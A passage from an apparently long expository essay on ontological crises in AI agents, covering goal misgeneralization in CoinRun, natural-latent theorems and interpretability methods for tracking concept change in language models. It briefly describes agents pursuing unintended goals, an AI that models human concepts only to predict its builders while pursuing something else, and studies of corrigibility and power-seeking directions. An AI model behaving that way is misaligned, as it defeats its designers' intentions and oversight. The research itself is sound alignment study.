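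A person can then look at one typical image for each hypothesis and choose between them. After this single choice, the agent trained for another 100,000 time steps using its own estimate of the chosen reward. It then got the coin in 71.7 percent of 50,000 new levels, compared with 59.1 percent for an agent with only the usual training and 55.5 percent for a simple program that kept moving or jumping to the right. A "prudent" version, which maximised the average of the two hypotheses without asking anyone, reached 65.4 percent.

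With that many levels, the differences are too large to be due to which levels were chosen. But a better goal may not explain all of them, because the improved agent had extra practice in levels like those of the test, and no comparison agent had the same practice with the wrong hypothesis. The algorithm is also proprietary, so other researchers can't easily check why it works. The most convincing evidence is a level in which the usual agent jumps endlessly against the right-hand wall while the improved one turns back for the coin.

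For the diamond maker, the method would be most useful after someone has described the alternatives. Suppose its new model represents isotopes, and it has stored examples of diamonds that it can redescribe in those terms. An algorithm of this kind might then produce two hypotheses, "all carbon" and "only carbon-12", for the designers to choose between, which is the outcome hoped for on Arbital.

The question would be harder to ask than in CoinRun, where a person shown a picture of a coin and a picture of a wall understands the difference at once. A carbon-14 diamond looks like any other diamond, so pictures would not show the designers what they were choosing between. The agent would have to explain neutrons to people who may not have the concept. It would also have to think of the right hypotheses. A picture of a diamond held in front of the camera fits the training images as well as a real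 diamond does, and the designers would not rule out that hypothesis by choosing between two isotope rules.

The prudent version, which asks nobody, would give carbon-14 half credit by default, much as adding the logarithms did.

Even a perfect remedy for goal misgeneralization would only partly resolve ontological crises. It would make an agent pursue the intended goal in every new situation, and the designers of the diamond maker presumably intended ordinary carbon to count. But if they had no intention about carbon-14, the agent would have no intended goal to follow in that case. More varied training, which works well in CoinRun, has the same limit, because designers can't add examples of a distinction they haven't thought of.

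### The gem and the line

The question of open choice arises more directly in Langosco's second maze than in CoinRun. The agent trained on yellow lines and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which reproduced the result in a simplified maze, describes the goal as ambiguous at that point. The agent misgeneralized if the designer meant it to find lines, but did well if the designer meant it to find yellow things.

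Stated as a conditional, the result passes the open-choice test because it leaves both answers possible and shows what depends on them. The formal definitions omit the condition. Langosco's definition requires the test reward to be low, so gems and red lines must already have assigned rewards. Definition 9 likewise requires a U that applies to every new distribution. Anyone who uses these definitions must fill in the missing values, and then the agent's choice of the gem looks like either a plain success or a plain mistake.

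The gem case still differs from the carbon-14 case, because the people who built the maze understood colour and shape before they started and could have said at any time which one they meant. The designers of the diamond maker may not learn that there is a question about carbon-14 until the agent does.

### The case for the reduction

A defender of the restatement can argue that if an agent still acts competently after an ontological crisis, its behaviour fits some goal in the new ontology. Either the designers would accept that goal, and no harm is done, or it matched their goal in every earlier situation and now differs from it. The second case is goal misgeneralization. Suppose an AI system running a giraffe reserve learns that giraffes are four species rather than one, and lets the northern giraffe die out because the total number of giraffes is rising. The conservationist who built the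 system would hardly care whether the problem began in its model of the world or in its goal.

The defender can also answer the objection about the corridor by treating the agent and its learning process as a single fixed system that takes its entire history as input. The general framework of Shah and colleagues already allows histories as inputs. On this view, the discovery of a fifth cell is a new input like any other, and there is no sharp line between learning something and meeting a new situation. Even the diamond maker that reorganises its memory has a new input at that moment, because its history is longer than ever before.

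This is a good argument, and it repairs most of the failure on coverage. But it requires an intended goal, U, that assigns a value to every possible history, including those in which the agent discovers neutrons. The forward map in a reduction must produce a complete instance of the new problem, and an instance of goal misgeneralization includes U. Writing down U for the new ontology requires deciding what to do about carbon-14. The reduction therefore works for ordinary carbon and for the right end of the corridor, where the designers' intention is clear. For the second cell, it works only after somebody has made that decision.

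### Whether there was a concept to generalize

Some alignment researchers think "misgeneralization" is the wrong word because it suggests that the agent had the intended concept and extended it badly. In their example, an AI system trained to make people happy could go wrong in two ways. It might pursue a single concept that matches happiness in ordinary life but also applies to people kept full of opioids. Or it might never have pursued anything like happiness, only a mixture of goals that happened to balance in training and later stopped balancing. In the first case, its makers have to correct the concept, but in the second they first have to get the system to care about one concept at all.

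The critics' main example of the second kind is evolution. Langosco and colleagues compare their agents to humans, who evolved under selection for reproductive fitness but care more about food and love than about the number of their descendants. The critics hold that people who use contraception haven't misgeneralized a concept of fitness, because no such concept was guiding them.

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by behaviour and make no claim about what is inside the agent, which is a fair defence of the term. De Blanc's problem does depend on what is inside the agent, though, because an ontological crisis requires a goal that was defined in terms of the old model. An agent that values "diamond" needs a new referent for the term when it loses its definition, but an agent that made diamonds only because of a balance of other goals has no such term to rebind. The CoinRun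 agent seems to be of the second kind, since the critic's estimates hardly depended on the coin even before anyone moved it.

Behaviour may not be enough to tell the two apart. In Brown and Young's mazes, one score per object predicted most of an agent's choices, as expected of an agent with a single coherent goal. Adding separate values for colour and shape also predicted the choices well. To find out whether a network's goal ever referred to coins or diamonds, researchers would need to know whether the network has a concept of them and whether its decisions depend on that concept.

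## Restating the crisis as a question about natural abstractions

When an agent's model of the world changes, it can keep a goal about diamonds only if something in the new model matches its old concept of a diamond. De Blanc looked for this match by comparing the structures of the two models. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, and his collaborators instead ask which concepts every good model of the same world would have to contain.

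### Values that depend on a model

They start from what Wentworth calls the pointers problem. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* introduces it with friends, cool-looking trees and British pantomime theatre. People cared about things like these long before they knew anything about quantum fields, and a physicist who learns that her friends consist of quantum fields goes on caring about her friends. In her model of the world, a friend is a latent variable. She sees a face and hears a voice, and infers the friend to explain both. Her values take latent variables of this kind as inputs. If L is one of them, its expected value to her is

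Σ P(L | observations) · U(L)

As with de Blanc's agent, the sum runs over possibilities that exist only in her model. To act on her values, an AI system therefore needs something in its own model that matches L, and it must connect its own goals to that thing. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* warns against a system that only tracks "quoted" human concepts, just as an anthropologist can know exactly what a community holds sacred without worshipping it.

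An ontological crisis resembles the pointers problem, except that the two models belong to one agent at different times rather than to two minds at the same time. In both cases, someone needs to translate a utility function over one model's latent variables into an equivalent one over the other's. This is much easier when both models have the same sensors and actions, as de Blanc assumed.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

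A litre of air contains about 25 sextillion molecules, and within moments their collisions make it hopeless to predict where any one of them will be. Anyone can still make predictions about the gas from a few numbers, such as its energy, volume and number of molecules. Wentworth argues that this is a fact about the gas and not about human minds, so an alien or an AI system would need the same numbers.

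The natural abstraction hypothesis extends this idea to trees, cars and most other things that people have words for. It predicts that many different kinds of mind will arrive at roughly the same concepts, because the world itself has convenient summaries. This claim is empirical, and the 2025 update to *The Plan*, Wentworth's research programme, proposes investigating it by checking the mathematics against many ordinary physical systems.

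The mathematics can be right even if the hypothesis is wrong. The mathematics shows what follows if a concept has certain properties, and the hypothesis is that most useful concepts have them.

### Alice, Bob and two conditions

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. These could be the two halves of a container of gas, or the first hundred rolls of a die and the next hundred. Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of observations, which the paper calls agreement on observables. But they may explain the observations differently. Alice might explain the rolls with a biased die, while Bob uses a large neural network.

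A latent variable L *mediates* between the two parts if it accounts for everything they have in common:

P(X₁, X₂ | L) = P(X₁ | L) · P(X₂ | L)

The first hundred rolls help predict the next hundred only because they reveal something about the die's bias, so they don't help someone who already knows the bias.

A latent variable is *redundant* if either part of the data alone is enough to work it out. In a picture of a bicycle, for example, any small patch of the frame shows the bicycle's colour.

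A natural latent meets both conditions. The usual example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. A cubic millimetre of air contains so many molecules that their average energy gives the temperature to within about two millionths of a degree, so you can work out the temperature from any small chunk. Once you know the temperature, examining one chunk doesn't help you predict anything more about another chunk far away.

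### Why a mediator contains whatever is redundant

Both of the paper's theorems rest on a short argument. Suppose that M mediates between X₁ and X₂, and that R is redundant, meaning it can be determined from either X₁ or X₂ alone. Then M determines R (Theorem 1).

To see why, suppose someone knows M but is still unsure about R. She could learn R from X₁, and that would give her information about X₂, because X₂ also determines R. But M mediates between X₁ and X₂, so once she knows M, she can't learn anything about X₂ from X₁. She therefore can't have been unsure about R.

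If the two conditions hold only approximately, so does the conclusion:

H(R | M) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

H(R | M) is the entropy that remains in R given M. The mediation error, ε_med, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the actual probability distribution and the one that would hold if M mediated perfectly. The redundancy error, ε_red, is the most entropy that can remain in R given only one of the two parts.

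In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol has a coin and considers every bias equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates perfectly between the two batches. The majority result of the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch will almost always have the same majority unless the coin is close to fair. On average, someone who sees only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about it.

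The paper leaves it as an exercise to show that the limit can be halved, since the first batch reveals its own majority without error. A direct calculation gives a true value of about 0.04 bits.

The result depends on having large batches. With one flip per batch, the second flip leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty about the first, out of a possible 1. The theorem then gives a limit of 1.84 bits, which is useless because one flip never contains more than one bit.

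### When translation is guaranteed

Theorem 2 concerns what Alice can know about Bob's concepts without examining his model. She assumes that they agree on the observables and that Bob has a latent variable, or a set of them, that mediates. Her own latent also mediates, and she wants a guarantee that it is a function of his, whatever his may be.

If her latent is natural, she has the guarantee, because the latent is redundant and so, by Theorem 1, Bob's mediator determines it. *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda* applies this to temperature. In any model that makes the same predictions about a gas, whatever mediates between two distant chunks of the gas must include its temperature.

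The converse holds as well, so a latent that isn't natural comes with no such guarantee. Bob might use X₁ itself as his latent variable. This trivially mediates, since someone who knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁ again. If Alice's latent is a function of any mediator Bob could choose, it has to be a function of X₁, and by the same argument of X₂. That makes it redundant. (Her latent has to mediate too, because otherwise she could choose a constant, such as the number 7, which is a function of everything.)

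For an agent that expects to change its model, this looks like a list of which concepts are safe. But the proof of the converse relies on a model that nobody would adopt, because it explains half a room using the complete state of the other half, which hardly explains anything. A concept that fails the test might still have a counterpart in every model that a sensible agent would consider.

### The temperature-keeping agent

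Alice can stand for an agent before it changes its model, and Bob for the same agent afterwards. Wentworth and Lorell suggest a similar reading for science: where the old theory predicted correctly, its natural latents will carry over to any new theory that explains the same observations.

De Blanc's temperature-keeping agent, which learns quantum physics, seems to be the ideal case, but it needs observables that both its old and new models describe. Wentworth and Lorell use the low-level states of chunks of gas as their observables. In the agent's old model, these are the positions and velocities of atoms, which the new model may not mention. The agent could instead use the readings of a hundred thermometers on the left of the room and a hundred on the right.

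The theorem then applies. The average reading on either side gives the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the errors on the two sides are independent. So the quantum model's explanation of why the two sides agree must determine the temperature through some function *f*. The agent can use U∘f as its new utility function, just as de Blanc's agent used U∘φ. Unlike φ, *f* doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of how to measure the mismatch between two models. For situations possible under both models, the shared predictions determine *f*.

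The redundancy condition creates a problem. If the temperature can be worked out from the readings on the left, then a goal about the temperature is equivalent to a goal about those readings, which is the kind of goal that de Blanc rejected. The two goals differ if the agent holds a lighter under the thermometers, but the shared predictions never covered that situation. A reader of *Why Care About Natural Latents?* had a similar worry and compared it to wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal.

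The agent could avoid this by using the air in the two halves of the room as its observables instead. Both models must then already describe the air in the same way, so part of the old ontology has to survive before the theorem can translate the rest. That assumption is reasonable for air and quantum physics, but it might not hold in a more thorough change of ontology.

The agent's own actions can also make its goal ambiguous. Temperature is a natural latent in a gas at equilibrium, but an agent that controls the temperature has to heat the room, which disturbs the equilibrium. With a radiator on the left, the two halves might be at 23 and 19 degrees, and measuring either half would not give a single temperature for both. The goal could then refer to the average temperature or to the temperature where somebody is sitting.

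### When the better model predicts something else

An agent usually replaces a model because the model predicted something wrongly, so the old and new models seldom agree on everything. The theorem requires them to agree only about X₁ and X₂. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* stresses this because two minds may have learned from different sources and disagree about the rest of the world. An agent can therefore use the theorem wherever its old model was right.

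That limits it in the cases that matter most. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are measurements of how a slow-moving body behaves in collisions, one set taken in the morning and the other in the afternoon. Newton's mass is close to a natural latent for these measurements, and it carries over to Einstein's theory. But at low speeds it matches both rest mass and relativistic mass, and the agent with the storage ring has to choose between them at high speeds, where the old model's predictions fail.

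Two agents can make nearly the same predictions without having corresponding latent variables. Wentworth's 2024 post *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* identifies this as a weakness of the theory, and a simple example shows how it happens. Alice believes that two hard drives, each holding a million random bits, are unrelated. Bob agrees, except that he allows a one-in-a-thousand chance that one drive is a copy of the other. If Alice is right, their predictions diverge by only 0.0014 bits. Alice needs no latent variable to connect the drives. Bob needs one that contains all the copied data if there is a copy. It is very nearly natural, with a redundancy error of about 0.011 bits, because either drive reveals everything except whether it was copied. Yet Bob's latent contains about 1,000 bits of information on average, and nothing in Alice's model corresponds to it. If an agent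 that thought like Bob had a goal about the copied data and then came to think like Alice, it would lose the concept even though its predictions had barely changed.

If Bob is right, the divergence is about 1,000 bits, so the agents are close by only one of the two measures. One author has suggested that a version of the theory based on the lengths of computer programs partly avoids the problem. A reader doubted this because both agents would still have to see the same data.

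The theorem works best when the agent reorganises its model without changing any predictions. Arbital's diamond maker did this when it began storing a diamond as a repeating pattern plus a list of flaws. Let X₁ and X₂ be the two halves of a stone. You can tell from either half whether the stone is a diamond, and if the halves have little else in common, "diamond" is close to a natural latent. The compressed model makes the same predictions, so it must still contain the concept in some form, even though it no longer lists neighbouring atoms.

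### Concepts that are not natural latents

For many pairs of observables, no useful natural latent exists. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact one requires a feature that both observables always share and that makes them independent once it is known. Two brothers' heights are related because they have the same parents. Knowing the parents' genes may make the heights nearly independent, but nobody can work out the genes from one brother's height, so the genes are not a natural latent. An agent with a goal about those genes would therefore have no guarantee that its concept will survive a change of ontology.

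This difficulty is likely to arise often for goals about people. Someone may care a great deal about whether a friend is sincere, even if nothing she sees or hears clearly shows it. One commenter on the paper pointed out that humans often care about things that typical sensors don't come close to determining.

Looser definitions might help. One requires only that each part alone be as informative about the latent as both together, even if neither determines it. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that whenever a latent of this looser kind exists, a strict one does too, but they later found a fatal flaw in the proof, and the question is still open.

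An agent's actions can also make a concept less natural. "Person" is a fairly clear category today partly because the species between humans and chimpanzees are extinct. A system that created intermediate minds would add cases that the old concept has never been used to classify.

### What a translation leaves out

Even when the theorem applies, it guarantees only that the old concept can be computed from the new model, and the computation might be very hard. If the new model stored the temperature in encrypted form, the theorem would still hold, but nobody without the key could recover the number.

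The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the agent will use the result. Once the temperature-keeping agent has its quantum model, it still has to find *f*, replace U with U∘f, and act on the new function. It might instead use *f* only to predict what its builders will say about the temperature, and pursue something else. This is another case of "quoted" concepts. Eliciting latent knowledge involves a related gap between what a system believes and what it reports.

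A natural latent carries information but doesn't determine what that information is about, which is a problem in the case of the missing sister. Suppose an agent is searching for a sister because two relatives have told it about her, and their stories match in every detail. Her name, age and home town are redundant, because either relative supplies them, and they explain why the stories match. The agent then discovers that the relatives invented her. Its new model explains the same stories just as well, so by the theorem it must contain the same details, now as the content of a lie. The theorem therefore guarantees an exact counterpart for the sister's description, even though the new model contains no sister.

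### Chemistry or weight

A carbon-12 diamond and a carbon-14 diamond behave almost identically in chemical tests. If the designers of the diamond maker choose such tests on the two halves of each stone as X₁ and X₂, "diamond" becomes a natural latent that ignores isotopes. The function *f* then maps a carbon-14 diamond to "diamond", so the stone counts fully as a diamond.

The designers could also weigh the stones. A diamond of pure carbon-14 would be about 17 percent heavier than an ordinary one of the same size. The old model gives every carbon atom the same mass, so it predicts the wrong weight for this stone and the theorem doesn't apply. If the designers instead look for natural latents in the new model, they find that each half of a stone reveals which isotope the stone contains. The isotope is therefore part of the latent, and the new model has two kinds of diamond instead of one.

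So the choice of observables settles whether carbon-14 counts, but someone has to make that choice, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either option. Designers who choose chemical tests have decided that only chemistry matters, perhaps without realising it.

The second cell of de Blanc's corridor works in the same way. Let X₁ be a record of the agent's moves and readings up to the present, and X₂ a record of what follows. The old and new models make the same predictions on trips that begin and end at the left wall and turn back before the fourth cell. On these trips, either record gives the number of steps from the left wall, and the old second cell becomes cell 2. On similar trips from the right wall, the count is from the right wall, and the old second cell becomes cell 3. Whether cell 3 gets full credit or none therefore depends on which trips the designers had in mind, whereas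 φ gave it half credit.

There are many natural latents to choose from. Adragna points out that a collection of dogs has a natural latent for "dog", but so does every subset, such as the grey dogs with three legs. Ten dogs form 1,013 groups of two or more. Adragna asks which of these latents we should expect an advanced AI system to learn. One answer is that a concept covering more of the world will usually be more useful, unless the agent has a special interest in a few particular dogs. Usefulness may predict which concepts an agent will have, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to value carbon-14. A jeweller and a physicist could both find the concept "diamond" useful and still disagree about radioactive diamonds.

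### Evidence that networks converge

Wentworth and Lorell cite several observations as evidence that different minds tend to share concepts. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, which suggests that they had picked out its likely meanings before hearing it. Neural networks seem to contain many structures that people can interpret. Engineers have also managed to graft parts of one network onto another and to merge whole networks.

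They also cite *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) by Minyoung Huh and colleagues, who proposed that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato, who compared the things we see to shadows of a deeper reality. On this view, photographs and sentences are both shadows of the same world, and networks trained on either should end up representing that world.

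*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) reported a more demanding test. An embedding is the list of numbers with which a model represents a piece of text, and the researchers translated one model's embeddings into another's without using any matched examples. In *E.G. Blee-Goldman's Shortform*, Blee-Goldman asked what this meant for the idea that AI systems might have fundamentally alien ontologies. Someone else in the thread asked Wentworth whether it was evidence for natural abstraction. The sceptical reply was that the default assumption about any empirical machine-learning paper should be that its authors aren't measuring what they think they are. That is a harsh rule, but notably it was applied here to a favourable result.

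Critics attribute the convergence to what people choose to record. Image models learn from people's photographs, and language models from people's writing. Cars appear in both because people drive them, photograph them and talk about them. Two networks could learn the same concept of a car from such data even if a very different mind would not arrive at it. The critics add that the best-documented shared features are simple, such as edge and curve detectors, which are close to mathematically optimal for describing small image patches. They think the evidence is much weaker for concepts like "dog".

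A defender can reply that networks trained on a wide enough range of data would converge anyway. The critics answer that even the widest dataset contains only what human instruments recorded. They also doubt that physics provides a single set of concepts to converge on, since theories for different scales don't always fit together smoothly. One of their examples is temperature, which is a matter of molecular motion in a gas but can't be in pure radiation, which has no molecules. This example is a weaker objection to natural latents than to the broader hypothesis, because the theorem identifies temperature by the information it gives about two parts of a system, and those parts can be made of different things in different systems.

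For ontological crises, the argument about shared data matters more. If today's networks share concepts because they learn from people, designers can expect a system trained in the same way to share them too. They can't infer much about a system that has begun to learn from its own experiments, which is also more likely to make the next discovery like that of neutrons. The evidence also compares different networks, whereas an ontological crisis happens when a single agent replaces its model with a better one.

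### Applying the theory to language models

In the forum discussion of *Natural Latents*, a reader asked how the work might lead to applications in AI safety. Someone replied that anyone trying to apply it directly to language models is probably deeply confused about natural abstractions, language and agency. The person replying was almost certainly Wentworth or Lorell, since they described what "we" are working towards and referred the reader to *The Plan*.

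This seems to conflict with *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, which gives the example of a researcher examining a neural network that predicts die rolls. She finds a pattern of activations that mediates between the first hundred rolls and the next hundred, so she can conclude that it encodes the die's bias, possibly along with other things. If the pattern can also be estimated from either set of rolls, it encodes only the bias.

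The difference may lie in the observables. Alice observes the rolls, which are the events her concept of bias is about. A language model observes words, and topic, style and language are among the things that connect two halves of a document. A natural latent over sentences about forests describes how people write, and might not match a natural latent over forests. The same post also says that everyday concepts will probably turn out to be structures built from several natural latents. Those structures were still being worked out when the post was written.

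Some critics complain that no one has yet used the theory to identify a single concept in a real language model. The forum reply suggests that its developers don't regard this as the right test at present. Either way, the theorems aren't evidence about what happens to a language model's concepts during training.

### How the restatement does on the four tests

Wentworth and Lorell's work suggests a definition of an ontological crisis, though they don't give one themselves. An agent has a crisis when its utility depends on a latent variable in its old model that is not a function of the latent variables in its new one.

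This definition works well for concepts that disappear. It includes the diamond maker whose new physics doesn't determine "carbon", and correctly excludes the one that has only reorganised its memory and can still recover the concept. It works badly for concepts that split. When giraffes became four species, the total number of giraffes was still a function of the four populations, so by this definition the conservationist has no crisis. The same is true when the concept of carbon splits. A more detailed model usually determines a less detailed concept, which is why it raises questions that the old goal didn't answer.

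The definition passes the separation test. AIXI's utility depends on a reward signal, not on a latent variable. AIXI-atomic never acquires a new model, and neither does the agent in CoinRun when someone moves the coin. A robot that finds a second route to the kitchen keeps its concept of the kitchen. However, researchers might struggle to check the definition's conditions in a real network.

Solutions transfer further here than they did for model splintering, where somebody had to supply the map from new environments to old ones. The agent can in principle find *f* from its own two models, without anyone marking the diamonds in the new one. For ordinary carbon, finding *f* would accomplish most of the rebinding, once somebody has chosen the observables and the agent has connected its goal to the result. It would not help with the storage ring, because the theorem does not cover speeds at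 which the old model's predictions fail.

The restatement fails the test of open choice if designers choose one pair of observables and treat *f* as the answer. The conservationist's surveys count giraffes, so *f* adds up the four populations, and the plan that sacrifices the northern giraffe counts as a success. Designers can fix this by trying several pairs they consider reasonable. If every pair leads to the same translation, as with ordinary carbon, the old goal was clear enough, but if the translations differ, as with carbon-14 or the second cell, the agent should ask. This applies Field's rule for "mass" to observables, and it still relies on people to say which pairs are reasonable.

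### Predicting that crises will be rare

Someone who accepts the natural abstraction hypothesis might think it largely removes the problem of ontological crises. If most human concepts are natural, almost any good model will have counterparts to them, so an agent will seldom lose a concept that its goal depends on.

This is a prediction about how often crises will occur, and it could be true even if nobody ever found a way to resolve one. It could also be true of lost concepts and false of split ones, since if every agent has the concept of carbon, every sufficiently advanced agent also discovers isotopes. The evidence for convergence bears on this prediction but not on what the diamond maker should do with its carbon-14.

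The prediction would still be useful if well supported, because designers could spend less effort on recovering concepts and more on deciding borderline cases. To support it, researchers would need to follow individual systems as their models improve and record which concepts survive.

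## Restating the crisis as measurable change in internal concepts

Researchers have begun to track how the concepts in individual networks change as the networks learn. Their results suggest that an ontological crisis can be restated as an internal concept shift, which is a change in what a network's concept covers or in how the network uses it.

### Position, coverage and effect

Suppose engineers have a network that sorts stones and want to know whether its concept of a diamond changed during a month of further training. Their test cases need to include unusual stones, because the old and new networks could agree on ten thousand ordinary diamonds and pebbles and still disagree about every diamond made of carbon-14.

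Next, the engineers extract the concept from each version of the network, as a direction or a feature. They then have to align the two activation spaces, because the same coordinates may mean different things before and after the training. One way is to give both versions the same inputs and find the rotation R that brings the old activations as close as possible to the new ones, by minimising

Σₓ ‖R·h_old(x) − h_new(x)‖²

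These inputs should have nothing to do with diamonds. Otherwise the rotation may absorb part of the change that the engineers are looking for.

Finally, they compare three properties of the concept: its position (where its direction points), its coverage (which test cases activate it), and its effect (how the network's output changes when the engineers strengthen or remove it). If only the position changes, the concept has moved but its coverage and effect are the same. If carbon-14 diamonds no longer activate the concept, its coverage has changed. If they still activate it but the network has stopped putting them in the diamond tray, the network may be using the concept differently.

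### Four ways to extract a concept

A linear probe needs labelled examples. The usual kind computes the probability that an input shows a diamond:

p(x) = σ(w·h(x) + b)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is close to 1 for diamonds and close to 0 for everything else. The resulting *w* is the direction for "diamond".

A contrastive direction is simpler to calculate. Researchers collect pairs of inputs that differ in the concept, average the activations on each side, and subtract:

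d = μ_pos − μ_neg

*d* also includes any other systematic difference between the two sides. If every diamond was photographed on velvet, *d* is partly a direction for velvet.

With either method, the researchers must already know which concept they want. A sparse autoencoder can find concepts that nobody listed. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a long list of features, called a dictionary, with only a few features active at a time:

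f = ReLU(W_enc·h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec·f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of *f* is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. Training makes the rebuilt activations ĥ resemble the real ones, *h*, and penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once. Researchers then read the texts that most strongly activate a feature and try to name the feature.

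Autoencoders trained on two versions of a network will number their features differently. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) warns that matching these features is error-prone, because autoencoders trained from different random starting points learn partly different features.

A crosscoder avoids the matching by using one dictionary for all the versions. Each version *t* has its own encoder and decoder, but they share a single list of strengths:

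f = ReLU(Σₜ W_encᵗ·hᵗ + b_enc)

ĥᵗ = W_decᵗ·f + b_decᵗ

Feature 812 is then the same feature in every version, although its direction may differ between versions. The length of its decoder column in each version, called the decoder norm, indicates how strongly that version contains the feature. If the norm is near zero in January and large in June, the feature formed between those months.

A drawback of the shared list is that a feature in it can't easily change what it responds to. Suppose that in January a network had one concept that responded to all diamonds, and that in June the same concept responded only to carbon-12 diamonds. The crosscoder would probably describe this one concept with two features.

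| Feature | Active for | Norm in January | Norm in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Carbon-12 diamonds | 1 | 1 |
| B | Carbon-14 diamonds | 1 | 0 |

This looks like one concept that persisted and another that disappeared. To see that a single concept has narrowed, a researcher would have to notice that A and B pointed in the same direction in January. *Learning to Read Out* describes a crosscoder that relaxes this restriction for the network's final step, in which it scores possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). The tokens that activate a feature can change during training while the feature keeps its number.

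### Three false alarms

A rotation can make a concept seem to disappear. Suppose training rotates every activation in a layer by R, and rotates the next layer's weights, W, to compensate:

(W·Rᵀ)(R·h) = W·h

The next layer receives exactly what it received before, so the network behaves the same on every input. But in two dimensions, a quarter turn moves the direction (1, 0) to (0, 1). The old and new directions have a cosine similarity of zero, and the old probe reads the wrong coordinate.

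A probe can also track something that merely accompanies the concept. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's language model Gemma 3. They gave the model yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, each followed by "yes" or "no". The probe learned to separate factual from non-factual answers. When the researchers then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers, the probe's classifications reversed too.

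Gemma's internal model of physics had probably not changed. The researchers suggest that the probe may have found a direction representing the answer Gemma is supposed to give, which is normally the factual one.

The third false alarm comes from the size of the dictionary. If a researcher finds one feature for giraffes with a small dictionary and four with a large one, the network may appear to have learned the four species that zoologists now recognise, when only the dictionary has changed. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders with between 6,144 and 98,304 features on a layer with 768 activations. The larger crosscoders rebuilt the activations better, and in rare cases they split a very active feature into several with similar meanings and directions but slightly different patterns of activity. Researchers who see a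 split should therefore check whether a larger dictionary also finds it in the old network.

### Concepts that form during pretraining

In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Ge and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved 154 snapshots during training. For two of the models, one with 160 million parameters and the other with 6.9 billion, the researchers trained crosscoders on 32 of these snapshots, from before the first training step to step 143,000.

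Some features were present in the random starting network and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 and usually lasted for more than 60 percent of the snapshots. Features that respond to the previous token mostly formed between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while features that recognise a repeated sequence mostly formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

The features' directions changed sharply at around step 1,000 and became nearly orthogonal to their earlier directions. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.04 in size, so the old and new directions were roughly as different as unrelated ones. Some of this apparent movement may not be real, because the comparison includes features that had hardly begun to form by step 1,000, and their earlier directions could be mostly noise.

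The same study provides better evidence of a change in use. In a sentence beginning "The teachers near the desk", the model has to choose "are" over "is". Removing a few dozen features disrupted this ability, and keeping only those features largely preserved it. Different features had the largest influence on the choice at different points in training.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, measured such influence directly in three models of about a billion parameters. For a sentence with one right and one wrong continuation, they calculated

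m = log p(wrong) − log p(right)

and estimated how much *m* would rise if they removed a feature. They then compared the sizes of these effects at three points in training. In their version of Pythia, accuracy on verb agreement climbed from about 50 percent to over 90 percent by the time the model had read 4 billion tokens, and then stayed level up to 286 billion.

The features behind that accuracy kept changing. One that detected the letters "-ans", as in "vans", had 53 percent of its total effect at 1 billion tokens, 33 percent at 4 billion and 15 percent at 286 billion. Another, which detected prepositions, had 99 percent of its effect at 286 billion. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, early features were often specific to one language, and later ones were more often shared across several.

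This resembles Arbital's diamond maker, which finds a better way to store diamonds while its physics stays the same. Pythia's performance on one task stayed about the same while the concepts that produced it changed, but its other predictions may have improved. The researchers acknowledge that naming features is partly subjective and that their gradient method doesn't guarantee a causal effect. They inferred the merging of languages by reading the texts that activated each feature, so the study is weaker evidence for a change of coverage than for a change of use.

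### Concepts under further training

After pretraining, developers train a model to answer questions, refuse harmful requests and do particular jobs. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) took four models that had already had this training and trained them further on mathematics or programming. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which the models learned from worked solutions, and reinforcement learning, in which the models wrote their own solutions and a program scored them.

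The researchers extracted contrastive directions for seven concepts: refusal, sycophancy, stereotype, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), self-awareness, power-seeking and coordination with other AI systems. For each, they compared the distance between the two averages before and after training:

‖μ_pos − μ_neg‖ after / ‖μ_pos − μ_neg‖ before

Supervised fine-tuning reduced this distance for several concepts, including refusal and power-seeking, but had little effect on stereotype and coordination. Reinforcement learning left most distances nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning also changed behavioural scores more, by an average of 4.96 percentage points across 60 combinations of model and measure, compared with 1.53 for reinforcement learning.

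Rotating the whole space doesn't change distances, so this measure avoids the first false alarm. But it doesn't show which cases a concept covers, or even whether the network has become worse at telling the two groups apart. Suppose the groups' averages start 10 units apart, with a typical spread of 2 units within each group. If training reduces the distance to 8.7 and the spread to 1.5, the ratio of new distance to old is 0.87, but the distance has gone from 5 times the spread to 5.8 times.

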